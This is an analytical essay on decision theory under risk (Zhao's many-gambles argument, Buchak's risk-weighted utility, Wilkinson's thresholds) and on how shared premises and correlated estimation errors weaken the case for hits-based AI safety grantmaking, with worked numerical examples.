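# Correlated bets and shared premises: how far many-gambles reasoning applies to AI safety grants

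## What is the many-gambles argument, and what does it assume?

According to the many-gambles argument in decision theory, even an altruist who dislikes risk should choose whatever does the most good on average, because each choice is one of a long series of independent choices over which good and bad luck cancel out. Philanthropists rely on similar reasoning when they make grants that will probably fail. Some of them fund AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. Many grants in that field pay off only if the same few uncertain claims about AI are true, so the argument's assumption of independence matters.

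### Expected value and two models of risk aversion

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Michael Zhao gives a simple case in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. A disease has infected 1,000 people, and an official must choose between two responses. One has an even chance of saving everyone or nobody, and the other is certain to save 400. The expected values are 500 and 400 lives, so a risk-neutral official, who ranks options by expected value alone, takes the gamble.

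Many people would take the 400. Zhao sees nothing obviously wrong with that, and complains that defenders of expected value have mostly assumed their view instead of arguing for it. They also can't explain the preference by saying that each extra life matters less, as each extra dollar does to its owner, because the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. People who take the 400 are averse to risk itself, meaning they prefer a safer option to a riskier one of equal, or somewhat higher, expected value.

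Decision theorists have two main ways to model this. Expected utility theory represents an agent's attitude to risk with a utility function, which converts the value of outcomes into numbers that reflect the agent's preferences. If the function is concave, meaning that it flattens out as value rises, the agent is risk-averse. With a square-root function, for example, the certain 400 lives have a utility of √400 = 20, while the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × √1,000, or about 15.8, so the official chooses the certain 400. Utility in this sense doesn't measure moral worth, so an official with this function can still hold that every life counts equally.

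The philosopher Lara Buchak leaves the value of outcomes alone and adjusts the probabilities. In her risk-weighted expected utility (REU), one starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

REU = u₁ + (u₂ − u₁) × r(p₂) + (u₃ − u₂) × r(p₃) + …

Here u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on are the utilities of the outcomes from worst to best, and p₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as u₂. With r(p) = p and utility proportional to value, REU is the same as expected value. The standard risk-averse example is r(p) = p², which gives a one-half chance a weight of one quarter. The disease gamble then has an REU of 0 + 1,000 × ¼ = 250, well below 400. An agent with r(p) = p² values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent tries, because p² is the chance that both tries reach a given level.

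Buchak applies the theory to philanthropy in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, arguing among other things that avoiding risk can be a good reason to divide money between several charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one.

### One toss and a hundred tosses

Suppose someone offers a bet on a fair coin that wins $200 or loses $100. Many people refuse, although the bet is worth $50 on average. Far fewer would refuse a hundred such bets. A player loses money over the hundred only if they win 33 or fewer of them, and Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, puts the chance of that at 1 in 2,300.

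The reason is that the expected winnings grow in proportion to the number of tosses, n, while the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average, grows only in proportion to √n. It grows more slowly because good and bad results partly cancel out when the tosses are independent. A hundred tosses therefore have a hundred times the expected gain of one toss but only ten times the standard deviation.

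| Tosses | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Chance of losing money | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $150 | 50% | −$25 |
| 10 | $500 | $474 | 17% | $236 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | 0.04% | $4,155 |

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered this bet to colleagues over lunch, and one of them turned down a single toss but asked for a hundred. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson proved that nobody who maximizes expected utility can answer that way, provided they would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth the series might bring them to. The proof depends heavily on that condition. Samuelson's last footnote allows that a long series may be worth taking when the condition fails, and by Rabin's calculation anyone who met it would also turn down an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000.

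### Zhao's argument

Zhao thinks the table alone does not show that everyone should maximize expected value. People rarely face the same grave decision twice, so it is unclear why imaginary repetitions should guide a real choice. A long run also never makes the better result certain. If officials faced the disease case 100 times and gambled each time, they would still have a 1.8% chance of saving fewer people than the safe response would have saved (Zhao's figure of 2.8% includes ties). Telling risk-averse people that 1.8% is small enough to ignore begs the question against them, because being risk-averse means giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants.

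Zhao repairs the argument by asking what a risk-averse agent would themselves prefer for the series as a whole. The central principle, which Zhao calls long-run preference, says that all but extraordinarily risk-averse agents will prefer taking the riskier option in every decision in a series to taking the safer option in every one, if four conditions hold. The series must be long enough. The gambles must be probabilistically independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the chances of another. The riskier option must have the higher expected value in each decision. And the series must be "well-behaved", which means that no single decision has stakes that swamp all the rest, and that the advantage in expected value doesn't shrink towards zero while the risks stay as large.

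This version of the argument improves on the naive one because the decisions need not resemble each other. An official may face only one epidemic in a career but still makes hundreds of other uncertain decisions.

The principle rests on a theorem by the economist Stephen Ross. If the gambles in a series are independent and well-behaved, and each has a positive expected value, then an expected-utility maximizer will always accept the whole series once it is long enough, even if they would refuse each gamble alone. The theorem assumes that utility does not fall exponentially as losses grow. Formally, U(x)e^(ax) must tend to zero as x falls towards minus infinity, for every positive a. This assumption is needed because the probability of an overall loss shrinks roughly exponentially as the series lengthens, while the largest possible loss keeps growing. If the disutility of losses also grew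 exponentially, it could offset the shrinking probability.

Zhao gets from accepting gambles to preferring one series over another by treating each decision as a gamble on the difference between its two options. Choosing the risky response to the disease means accepting an even chance of saving 600 more people or 400 fewer, an average gain of 100 lives. The agent will accept a long run of such gambles, and in the disease case a short run is enough. With square-root utility, gambling every time is the better plan over three independent repetitions. With r(p) = p², it takes eight repetitions, for which the REU of the gambles is about 3,214 lives, compared with a certain 3,200.

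The argument so far concerns whole series of choices, but an agent makes only one choice at a time. Zhao offers two ways to apply it to single choices. One is resolute choice, which means picking the best plan for a whole series of decisions and then following it in each of them, even where the agent would have chosen differently had the decision stood alone. The main rival is sophisticated choice, in which agents predict what they will do later and take that into account now. Zhao shows how sophisticated choice can lead to a lifetime of safe choices, even though the agent dislikes that plan and could have carried out the better one. In the last decision of a lifetime no series remains, so the agent plays safe. Foreseeing this, the agent may also play safe in the decision before it, and so on back to the start.

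The other way to extend the argument to a single gamble is to consider the gambles of many agents instead of one agent's gambles over time. Under Zhao's version of rule consequentialism, each agent should follow the rule that would yield the most preferable spread of outcomes if everyone adopted it. If all disease-control agencies gamble when the odds favour it, the results will almost certainly be better than if they all play safe. So each agency should follow that rule, even if it will face only one epidemic.

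Resolute choice can justify maximizing expected value only for an agent who has many gambles ahead, and Zhao concedes that someone near the end of life with a few decisions left may have no reason to do so. Rule consequentialism covers that person too, and it would also cover a small donor who makes one grant a year. But such an agent could reply that they don't control what others do and that, whatever others do, they would still prefer the safer option. Zhao answers that this agent is claiming an exemption from a rule they want everybody else to follow, and so fails to treat others as equals. That answer may well persuade someone who thinks of morality as fair terms between agents, but a funder who cares only about how many people get helped has less reason to accept it.

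Thoma (2019) builds on the same idea in *Risk aversion and the long run*. She argues that under common assumptions about choice over time, Buchak's theory makes about the same recommendations as the orthodox theory it was meant to replace.

### How long is long enough?

Hayden Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, set out to prove the limiting results more carefully and was less impressed by them. Suppose an agent chooses between two options, L and M, n times with independent results, and L has the higher expected value. Wilkinson's Theorem 1 concerns expected utility. For any increasing utility function whose absolute risk aversion (a measure of its curvature, −u″/u′) strictly rises or strictly falls as value increases, choosing L every time is better than choosing M every time once n is large enough. Theorem 2 is the matching result for REU and holds for any continuous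 function r. Wilkinson also extends both theorems to a one-off choice followed by enough other gambles. As stated, Theorem 1 is slightly too broad, because a function can have falling absolute risk aversion and still fall exponentially for losses, so the theorem needs the same limit that Zhao takes from Ross.

Repetition doesn't change the choices of agents with constant absolute risk aversion. These agents have exponential utility functions of the form 1 − a^(−v), with a greater than 1. When gambles are independent, the average of a^(−v) over the whole series is the product of the averages for each round, so the option that is better for one round is better for any number of rounds. Zhao regards such agents as too extreme to worry about. For example, an agent with the utility function −4^(−x), where x is in dollars, would rather lose $50 for certain than run a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of losing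 $100.

A more ordinary exception is a tie in expected value. A risk-averse agent prefers saving one life for certain to a coin flip that saves two or none, and will also prefer saving a thousand lives for certain to a thousand such flips.

A theorem about what happens for large enough n is also little help to someone who will make only forty decisions. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $50 can pay for surgery that cures one person of blindness, or give to a lobbying charity with a 1% chance of preventing 101 cases. The expected values are 1 and 1.01 cases. With square-root utility, lobbying becomes the better policy only after more than 2,540 repetitions. With logarithmic utility, it takes 5,060.

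For REU, Wilkinson reports far smaller numbers, 11 repetitions under r(p) = p² and 55 under r(p) = p⁴. Both figures are wrong by Wilkinson's own formula, which puts the switch near 321,000 repetitions under p² and 1.07 million under p⁴. Eleven attempts have a 10.5% chance of producing any success, so under p² their REU is about 101 × 0.105², or 1.1, compared with 11 for eleven certain cures.

The blindness case takes far more rounds than the disease case because the gamble's advantage is much smaller relative to its risk. Under r(p) = p², the deduction for risk over n rounds is roughly 0.56 × σ × √n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single gamble. If the gamble's expected value exceeds that of a certain alternative by Δ per round, its lead after n rounds is Δ × n, which overtakes the deduction after about σ²/(πΔ²) rounds. In the disease case, σ is 500 and Δ is 100, which gives eight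 rounds. In the blindness case, σ is about 10 cures and Δ is 0.01 cures, which gives roughly 320,000. Square-root utility requires only about 2,500 rounds in the blindness case because its deduction hardly grows over a long series and settles at about 25 cures.

The correction helps Wilkinson's case. He concludes that risk aversion survives the long run, because moderately risk-averse agents with finite lives will still choose against expected value in many decisions, especially those with very high stakes. A threshold of 11 would have made the blindness example a weak illustration of this, but no donor will ever make 321,000 comparable gifts. So the many-gambles argument is strong when the risky option is clearly better on average, but it fails when that option's average advantage is small and its chance of success is low.

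### The argument in grantmaking

Grantmakers call this practice hits-based giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, described the approach for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder (since renamed Coefficient Giving, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review). Karnofsky wrote that the organisation was open to work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough, and suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of what philanthropy achieves. The examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. A portfolio with one such success and many failures would still have done very well per dollar. Karnofsky compared this approach to venture capital, where investors expect most of their start-ups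 to disappoint and a few to pay for the rest.

To show what a focus on expected value means, Karnofsky compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, and called them equally promising. They are for a risk-neutral funder, but the many-gambles argument cannot show that they are for a risk-averse one, because their expected values are exactly equal. The argument works only if the risky grant is better on average, and the number of grants it requires depends heavily on how much better. If success would prevent 5,500 deaths, a funder with r(p) = p² needs about 350 independent grants of this kind before preferring the risky policy, but only eleven if success would prevent 10,000.

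Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the funder's current statement, keeps the example and the comparison with venture capital but adds a caution. The funder's staff suspect that their estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and they see this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants in some cases. If they are right, a riskier grant that seems to have the higher expected value may not meet Zhao's requirement that it really does. Making many grants evens out luck but doesn't correct a habit of overestimating.

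AI safety funders reason in the same way. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, which pays for work on risks from AI, compares itself to a hedge fund or a venture capital firm that backs many start-ups in the hope of profiting from a few. It also points out that a failed start-up usually costs its investors no more than their stake, whereas a bad grant can do harm, for instance by speeding up AI development. The fund tries to screen out such grants. The many-gambles argument still applies when grants can do harm, but the possibility of harm lowers a grant's expected value and widens the spread of its outcomes, and both effects raise the number of grants the argument needs.

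Many donors fall far short of that number. In *Most donors get risk wrong*, the donation adviser Jack Lewars (2026) describes clients who say they have a high tolerance for risk but make fewer than ten grants a year. About 4% of venture investments return more than ten times the money put in. At that rate, a donor who makes five grants has an 82% chance of no big success. Lewars recommends giving through pooled funds, some of which make over a hundred grants a year.

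On the same figures, a funder needs 74 grants for a 95% chance of at least one hit, which a large fund can manage. But that calculation multiplies 0.96 by itself 74 times, which is valid only if one grant's failure doesn't change the odds of the next. Zhao excludes the case where a single coin toss settles every bet. If a fund's grants all assume that advanced AI is still decades away, or that a certain kind of safety research can work at all, the fund is closer to that case than its 74 grants make it appear. A funder can meet the requirement for a long series by making more grants or by pooling money with others, but more grants don't make the bets independent if they rest on the same premises. Of Zhao's four conditions, independence is the one most in doubt for AI safety grants.

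## What happens to the argument when many gambles share one premise?

In a footnote on the independence condition, Zhao describes what happens when it fails completely. If a single coin toss at the start decides all hundred rounds of a bet that wins $200 or loses $100, the series has two equally likely results, a gain of $20,000 and a loss of $10,000. This is the original bet with stakes a hundred times larger, and Zhao points out that nobody who refused one round would accept it. With r(p) = p², the series has an REU of −$2,500, compared with $4,155 for a hundred separate tosses.

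Making the bets smaller doesn't help either. Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. Dividing a fixed stake among many bets reduces risk, whereas adding more full-size bets increases the largest possible loss. But if one toss decides them all, a hundred small bets amount to a single bet of $100 against $200.

Zhao concludes that the many-gambles argument can't be extended to moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is true, because a theory that is true on one occasion is true on all the others. A donor who makes a hundred grants to reduce animal suffering, while unsure whether it matters as much as human suffering, has made one bet on that question. The same reasoning applies to many factual questions. For example, the questions of whether advanced AI will arrive soon and whether a certain kind of safety research can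 work each have one answer for all the grants that depend on them. Claims like these are shared premises, or cruxes, which are uncertain claims that several grants depend on to succeed.

Few grants are as completely dependent on each other as bets on the same coin toss. A small example from the philosopher Orri Stefánsson's *Longtermism and social risk-taking* lets us calculate the cases between independence and perfect correlation. A government planner considers policies that each have an even chance of making society lose 1 unit of wellbeing or gain 2. With r(p) = p², the planner rejects one such gamble, which has an REU of −0.25, or an independent pair. Three independent gambles have an REU of 0.09375, so the planner accepts them. If the three are perfectly correlated, so that all succeed or all fail, their REU is −3 + 9 × ¼ = −0.75, and the planner rejects them.

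The same reversal occurs for a planner who maximizes expected utility but counts each unit lost as three. Three independent gambles are worth 0.75 to this planner, and three perfectly correlated ones are worth ½ × (−9) + ½ × 6 = −1.5. (Stefánsson prints −6 for the second figure, having left out the one-half probability of the loss.)

Stefánsson says that how much correlation the argument can withstand depends on the gambles and on the planner's aversion to risk. Suppose that with probability ρ one toss decides all the gambles, and that otherwise each has its own toss. Then ρ is also the pairwise correlation, which measures from −1 to 1 how strongly the results of two gambles move together. The planner with r(p) = p² rejects the bundle of three once ρ exceeds about 0.06. This planner can accept a longer series at higher correlations, but rejects a series of any length once ρ exceeds about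 0.42. Negative correlation makes a bundle more acceptable. For example, two of these gambles that always have opposite results guarantee a gain of 1 unit.

Stefánsson's policy examples show how separate decisions can be correlated. If lifting Covid-19 restrictions in preschools turns out badly, lifting them in high schools probably will too. Stefánsson allows that even raising the top rate of tax and legalising recreational drugs, which look unrelated, may be dependent if the planner would learn something important about how people react to incentives from the failure of either. Two projects can therefore share a premise even though they have different aims and staff.

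### How correlation limits averaging

Suppose there are n gambles, each with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their total is the sum of the n separate variances plus a contribution of ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Variance of the average = σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]

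When ρ is zero, only the first term remains, and the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. When ρ is positive, the second term rises towards ρ while the first shrinks, so the variance of the average never falls below ρσ². *Random Forests*, a textbook chapter on a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses this formula to explain the method's design. Correlation between the trees limits what averaging can achieve, so the method makes the trees differ by restricting each one to a random selection of the variables at every step.

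The formula also makes it possible to express correlated gambles as a smaller number of independent ones. The effective number of gambles is how many independent gambles would give an average as variable as that of the correlated ones:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the equivalent number of independent gambles approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred gambles are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under ten.

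The same problem arises in investing. In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) considered the rule that investors should spread their money over all the securities with the highest expected return. The rule relied on the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent results approaches its expected value, to make the actual return almost equal to the expected one. Markowitz rejected the rule because the returns on securities are "too intercorrelated", so diversification cannot remove all the variance. A portfolio of sixty railway securities is less diversified than one of equal value spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time.

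In practice, some pairs of holdings are more strongly correlated than others, but the formula still works for holdings of equal variance if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, called the general version the "law of the average covariance" and stressed that when holdings are strongly correlated, a portfolio's returns vary widely no matter how many holdings it has.

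### A thousand grants on one premise

A correlation between grants as small as 0.005 can be enough to defeat the many-gambles argument.

Suppose a funder can make 1,000 grants of equal size. Each has a 1% chance of success if a certain premise is true and no chance if it is false, and the funder thinks the premise is 50% likely to be true. The grants are conditionally independent, meaning that once the funder knows whether the premise is true, one grant's success gives no further information about another's. The same money could instead fund 1,000 safe grants, each certain to do 0.3% as much good as one successful risky grant.

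A second funder also makes 1,000 grants, but each rests on its own unrelated premise, which has a probability of one half. In both portfolios each grant has a 0.5% chance of success, so both funders expect five successes. The safe grants are worth three successes, so a risk-neutral funder would choose the risky grants in either case.

The spread of results is very different. With separate premises, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. With a shared premise, the chance is ½ × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), or about 50%, because at least one success is nearly certain if the premise is true and impossible if it is false.

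For a funder with r(p) = p², this difference reverses the choice. The REU of the risky grants is the sum, over k = 1, 2, 3, …, of the squared probability of getting at least k successes. With separate premises the sum is about 3.76, which beats the safe option's 3. With a shared premise, each probability is half what it would be if the premise were certainly true, so its square is a quarter as large. The REU is therefore ¼ × 8.24, or 2.06, and the funder prefers the safe grants. Square-root utility also reverses the choice. The expected utility of the risky grants is about 2.17 with separate premises and 1.56 with a shared one, compared with √3, or 1.73, for the safe option.

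More grants don't restore the case for the risky option:

| Grants | Safe option | REU, separate premises | REU, shared premise | Effective number, shared premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3.76 | 2.06 | 166 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 46.0 | 23.6 | 195 |
| 100,000 | 300 | 487 | 246 | 199 |

If the grants rest on separate premises, the risky ones have a higher REU than the safe ones beyond about 370 grants, and the gap widens as more are added. The safe grants stay ahead when the risky ones all share a premise, because the risky grants' REU per grant approaches only 0.0025, compared with 0.003 for the safe option.

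The correlation in this example follows from the chances of success. Let q be the probability of the premise, a the chance of success if it is true and b the chance if it is false. A grant's overall chance of success is then m = qa + (1 − q)b. Two grants both succeed with probability qa² + (1 − q)b², and the amount by which this exceeds m² is their covariance, which simplifies to q(1 − q)(a − b)². Dividing by the variance of a single grant gives the correlation:

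ρ = q(1 − q)(a − b)² / [m(1 − m)]

With q = ½, a = 0.01 and b = 0, the correlation ρ is about 0.005. It is small because most of the uncertainty about any one grant comes from luck specific to that grant. Even if the premise is true, the grant will probably fail, so learning whether the premise is true changes the forecast for a single grant very little. Over 1,000 grants, though, the luck specific to each grant mostly cancels out, while the effect of the premise accumulates. The variance of the total number of successes is 29.95, and the premise accounts for 25 of that, or 83%. With separate premises, the variance would be less than 5. The shared premise's effect on the variance depends on the correlation multiplied by the number of grants, which here is about 5.

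Correlation should also be low whenever grants are long shots. If each grant had a 50% chance of success given the premise instead of 1%, ρ would be one third. But the grants would depend on the premise no more than before, since in both cases they all fail if it is false. A funder who practises hits-based giving could find almost no correlation between any two grants in the record and wrongly conclude that the portfolio is safe from shared failure.

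The effective number of gambles can mislead in a similar way. In the example, it is 166 for 1,000 grants and can never exceed 199. If 199 independent grants each had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that all would fail would be only 37%. For the grants that share a premise, that chance is at least 50% however many the funder makes. The effective number matches the variance of the results but not the shape of their distribution, so it is a good guide when results cluster around one average but a poor one when they fall into two widely separated groups.

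### What remains is a gamble on the premise

One way to try to save the many-gambles argument is to apply it separately to the case where the shared premise is true and the case where it is false. If the premise is true, the grants are independent, so by the law of large numbers the success rate settles at ten per 1,000 grants. If it is false, the rate settles at zero. In any series of conditionally independent gambles that is well-behaved in Zhao's sense, the average likewise approaches its mean given the premise (the conditional mean) as the series gets longer. This averages out the luck within each case but does not reduce the uncertainty about which case is real.

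*Random Forests* makes the same division in different terms. All the trees learn from one set of training data, but each also has its own randomness. Given the data, the trees are uncorrelated, so averaging can remove their separate randomness but not the variation that comes from which data were drawn. That remaining variance is ρσ², the limit in the formula for the variance of an average. For grants that share a premise, the limit is q(1 − q)(a − b)², the variance of a gamble that yields a with probability q and b otherwise.

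A long series of such grants therefore amounts to one large gamble on the premise. This may violate a second of Zhao's conditions, in addition to independence, because the stakes of the combined gamble may far exceed those of everything else the funder does.

Whether the many-gambles argument holds depends on how the risky and safe grants compare when the premise is true and when it is false. Suppose first that the risky grants have a 0.65% chance of success if the premise is true and a 0.35% chance if it is false. Their overall chance is still 0.5%, their results are still correlated, and their effective number still has a ceiling, of about 2,200. But the risky grants do better on average than the safe ones, at 0.3%, whether or not the premise is true. Over a long enough series they will almost certainly do more good in either case, so anyone who isn't extraordinarily risk-averse should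 still prefer them.

In the original example, the risky grants are better only if the premise is true. A long series of them has a 50% chance of yielding 0.01 successes per grant and a 50% chance of yielding none, while the alternative yields a certain 0.003. An agent who follows Buchak's theory accepts the risky series if r(½) is above 0.3. With r(p) = p², r(½) is 0.25, so the agent declines. A slightly less risk-averse agent with r(p) = p¹·⁵ has an r(½) of about 0.35 and accepts. A long enough series of independent gambles would bring these two agents to the same choice, but when the gambles share a premise, they keep disagreeing however long the series is.

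The risky option doesn't have to be better both when the premise is true and when it is false. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and the risky option averages five successes if the premise is true and two if it is false, while the alternative averages one and four. The risky option does worse if the premise is false, but it offers an even chance of five or two, while the alternative offers an even chance of four or one. Anyone who cares only about how much good results, and how probably, will prefer the risky option. The argument requires that the risky option's conditional means give at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success as the alternative's, and a better chance of reaching some. Being better in every case is the simplest way to meet that requirement.

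The size of the correlation doesn't determine which grants the funder should choose either, because the safe grants may depend on the premise too. Suppose each safe grant instead does 0.006 times as much good as a success if the premise is true and nothing if it is false. The safe grants' expected value is still three successes per 1,000 grants, and the risky grants are just as correlated as before. But now both options achieve nothing if the premise is false, and if it is true, the risky grants average ten successes while the safe grants do as much good as six. With r(p) = p², the REU is 2.06 for the risky grants and 6 × ¼ = 1.5 for the safe ones, so the funder should choose the risky grants.

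Once a funder has committed money to one kind of safety research, the many-gambles argument can justify choosing the riskier projects within it, because the shared premise affects all of them alike. But the argument can't show that a risk-averse funder should have chosen that research over an alternative that works whether or not the premise is true.

The argument requires the grants to be independent and the riskier option to have the higher expected value in each decision. Zhao allows the probabilities to be either objective chances or an agent's degrees of belief, but on either reading, a funder who is unsure of the shared premise can't know that both conditions hold. A defender might reply that the premise is not a matter of chance, since a kind of research either can work or it can't, and the funder's uncertainty has no effect on the grants. The grants would then be independent, and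 the correlation would exist only in the funder's beliefs. But measured by objective chances, the riskier option has the higher expected value only if the premise is true, which the funder doesn't know. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, the riskier option does have the higher expected value, but the grants are not independent.

Real premises are more complicated than the one in the example. Advanced AI could arrive at many different times, and a grant may depend on several premises at once. The result still holds, with a conditional mean for each combination of answers, so applying it requires knowing which premises a funder's grants share. The example also assumes that the funder commits to all the grants at once. A funder who made them one after another could learn from early failures and stop.

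### Errors that every estimate shares

So far, the funder's probabilities have been assumed correct, but in practice they are only estimates. Over many independent grants, the average result approaches the true mean, whatever the estimate was. Suppose that staff put each grant's chance of success at 0.5% when it is really 0.25%. Over a long series, the funder will get about 2.5 successes per 1,000 grants, fewer than the safe option's three, and making more grants makes this shortfall more certain.

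Each estimate equals the true value plus two errors, one shared by all the estimates and one specific to the grant. Averaging over many grants tends to cancel the grant-specific errors but leaves the shared error unchanged. Similarly, the trees in a random forest all have the same expected prediction, so averaging a thousand of them can reduce the variance but not the bias. The optimism that Coefficient Giving's staff suspect in their own estimates is a shared error.

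A funder could try to reduce the shared error by asking more people, but that works only if they make different mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They also found that the precision dependent sources can provide has an upper limit, which tends to be remarkably low.

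Economic forecasting gives an idea of how low the effective number can be. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which in recent decades has had about 40 participants. They averaged the forecasts of randomly chosen groups and measured how the mean squared error fell as the groups grew. It levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's error for economic growth and about 60% for inflation, and groups of five to ten achieved most of the reduction. A model in which every pair of forecasters' errors has the same correlation fits these results almost perfectly. The paper shows that this pattern can come from one common factor that affects all the forecasts equally, plus an independent error for each forecaster. By the formula for the effective number, a correlation of 0.8, roughly the figure for growth,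 means that even an unlimited number of forecasters would be worth only 1.25 independent ones.

Studies of AI models that judge other models' answers have found similar figures. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten such judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Better judges were not more independent. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine that was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

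Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures only how much independent information is lost. It doesn't predict how often a majority of the judges will be right, because that also depends on whether nearly all the judges share an error or only a few do. The same applies to the 1,000 grants, where the effective number understated the chance of total failure.

These correlations come from forecasters and AI judges, and grant evaluators' errors may be correlated to a different degree. Shared errors may also be harder to detect among grant evaluators. Forecasters of growth and inflation learn within about a year how wrong they were, and the researchers could score the AI judges against trusted answers. Evaluators who estimate a grant's effect on the risk of an AI catastrophe may never learn how wrong they were. If they have also read the same arguments and advised each other's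 organisations, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The effect of a shared error on the many-gambles argument depends on whether the funder has allowed for it. If not, the riskier option may have the lower expected value without the funder knowing, and following the argument then leads to the wrong choice even when the grants are independent. A careful funder will include the possibility of error in the probabilities. Suppose the funder thinks there is an even chance that the staff's estimates of 1% are right and an even chance that the grants are worthless. The overall estimate of 0.5% may then be reasonable, but all the grants share the premise that the staff's method is reliable, which has a probability of one half. Even if the grants have nothing else in common, the funder faces the same choice as in the example of the 1,000 grants, with a 50% chance of no success at all.

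## Does correlation matter if every grant bears on the same event?

In the example of the 1,000 grants, each success did a separate piece of good, so ten successes were worth ten times as much as one. But funders make many AI safety grants to lower the chance of a single event, an AI catastrophe. A portfolio of such grants can be one large gamble even if the grants share no premise, because all their value depends on whether that catastrophe happens. The effect of correlation on the portfolio then depends on how the successes combine.

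### When every success removes the same amount of risk

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without the grants, and each success removes one percentage point. The funder expects five successes, so the expected chance of catastrophe is 15%. If the grants rest on separate premises, the number of successes will usually be between three and seven, which leaves a risk of 13% to 17%. If they share a premise, the risk stays at 20% when the premise is false and falls to around 10% when it is true. Each case has a probability of one half, so the overall chance is again 15%. (These figures ignore the very small chance of more than 20 successes, when there would be no risk left for the extra ones to remove.)

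For a funder who cares only about whether the catastrophe happens, the two portfolios are the same gamble, and correlation adds no further risk. The probability of catastrophe is 15% under either portfolio. Expected utility and REU depend only on the outcomes and their probabilities, so both rank the portfolios equally.

If the grants share a premise, their results resolve slightly more of the uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen, but the total uncertainty stays the same. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 15% is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. Uncertainty about how many grants will succeed accounts for 0.4% of that variance with separate premises and 2.3% with a shared one. The rest is uncertainty about the catastrophe that remains after the grants' results are known.

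Independence also helps less than it did before. Over many independent grants, the reduction in risk becomes predictable, but all the grants bear on the same event, so even a thousand of them can prevent at most one catastrophe. A funder who knew that exactly five grants would succeed would still face a 15% chance of catastrophe. The world survives in the other 85% of cases, but in most of those it would have survived without the grants. The grants prevent a catastrophe in 5% of cases.

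The many-gambles argument would apply if there were many worlds. If a thousand worlds faced independent risks of 20%, and each cut its risk to 15%, about 850 would survive instead of 800, with a standard deviation of only about 11. Almost anyone would prefer that policy to one that was certain to do a little good in each world. But there is only one world, so the argument doesn't apply, whether or not the grants share a premise.

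Yet a funder may not need the many-gambles argument. Suppose the safe grants act on the same catastrophe, and each is certain to remove 0.003 percentage points of risk. A thousand of them cut the risk to 17%, while the risky grants cut it to 15%. Anyone who wants to avoid the catastrophe should then choose the risky grants, however risk-averse they are and whether or not the grants share a premise.

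A funder with r(p) = p² should apply risk aversion to the catastrophe itself, because percentage points matter only as reductions in its probability. If the funder instead treats the points as the good that the grants produce, risky grants that share a premise have an REU of only 2.06, as before, while the safe ones are worth a certain 3. The funder would then choose the safe grants by mistake, accepting a 17% chance of catastrophe when 15% was available. Risk aversion can still affect the choice if the safe alternative does good of another kind, such as preventing deaths from malaria, since the funder must then weigh a lower chance of catastrophe against a certain gain.

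### When one success is enough, or several are needed

Suppose that any one success would prevent the catastrophe. With separate premises, all 1,000 grants fail about 0.67% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to about 0.13%. With a shared premise, they all fail together about half the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 10%. The expected number of successes is the same, but the shared premise makes the catastrophe 75 times more likely. Correlation now lowers the portfolio's expected value, so it matters to a risk-neutral funder too.

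Correlation matters here because only the first success has any value. When a shared premise is true, about nine of the ten successes are redundant. Separate premises spread the successes more evenly over the possible cases, so fewer are redundant.

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), the philosopher Petra Kosonen describes a case with this structure. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If enough of them fire, at least one will probably succeed. This holds only if the systems miss for largely unrelated reasons. If they all relied on the same wrong estimate of the asteroid's path, firing more of them would not help.

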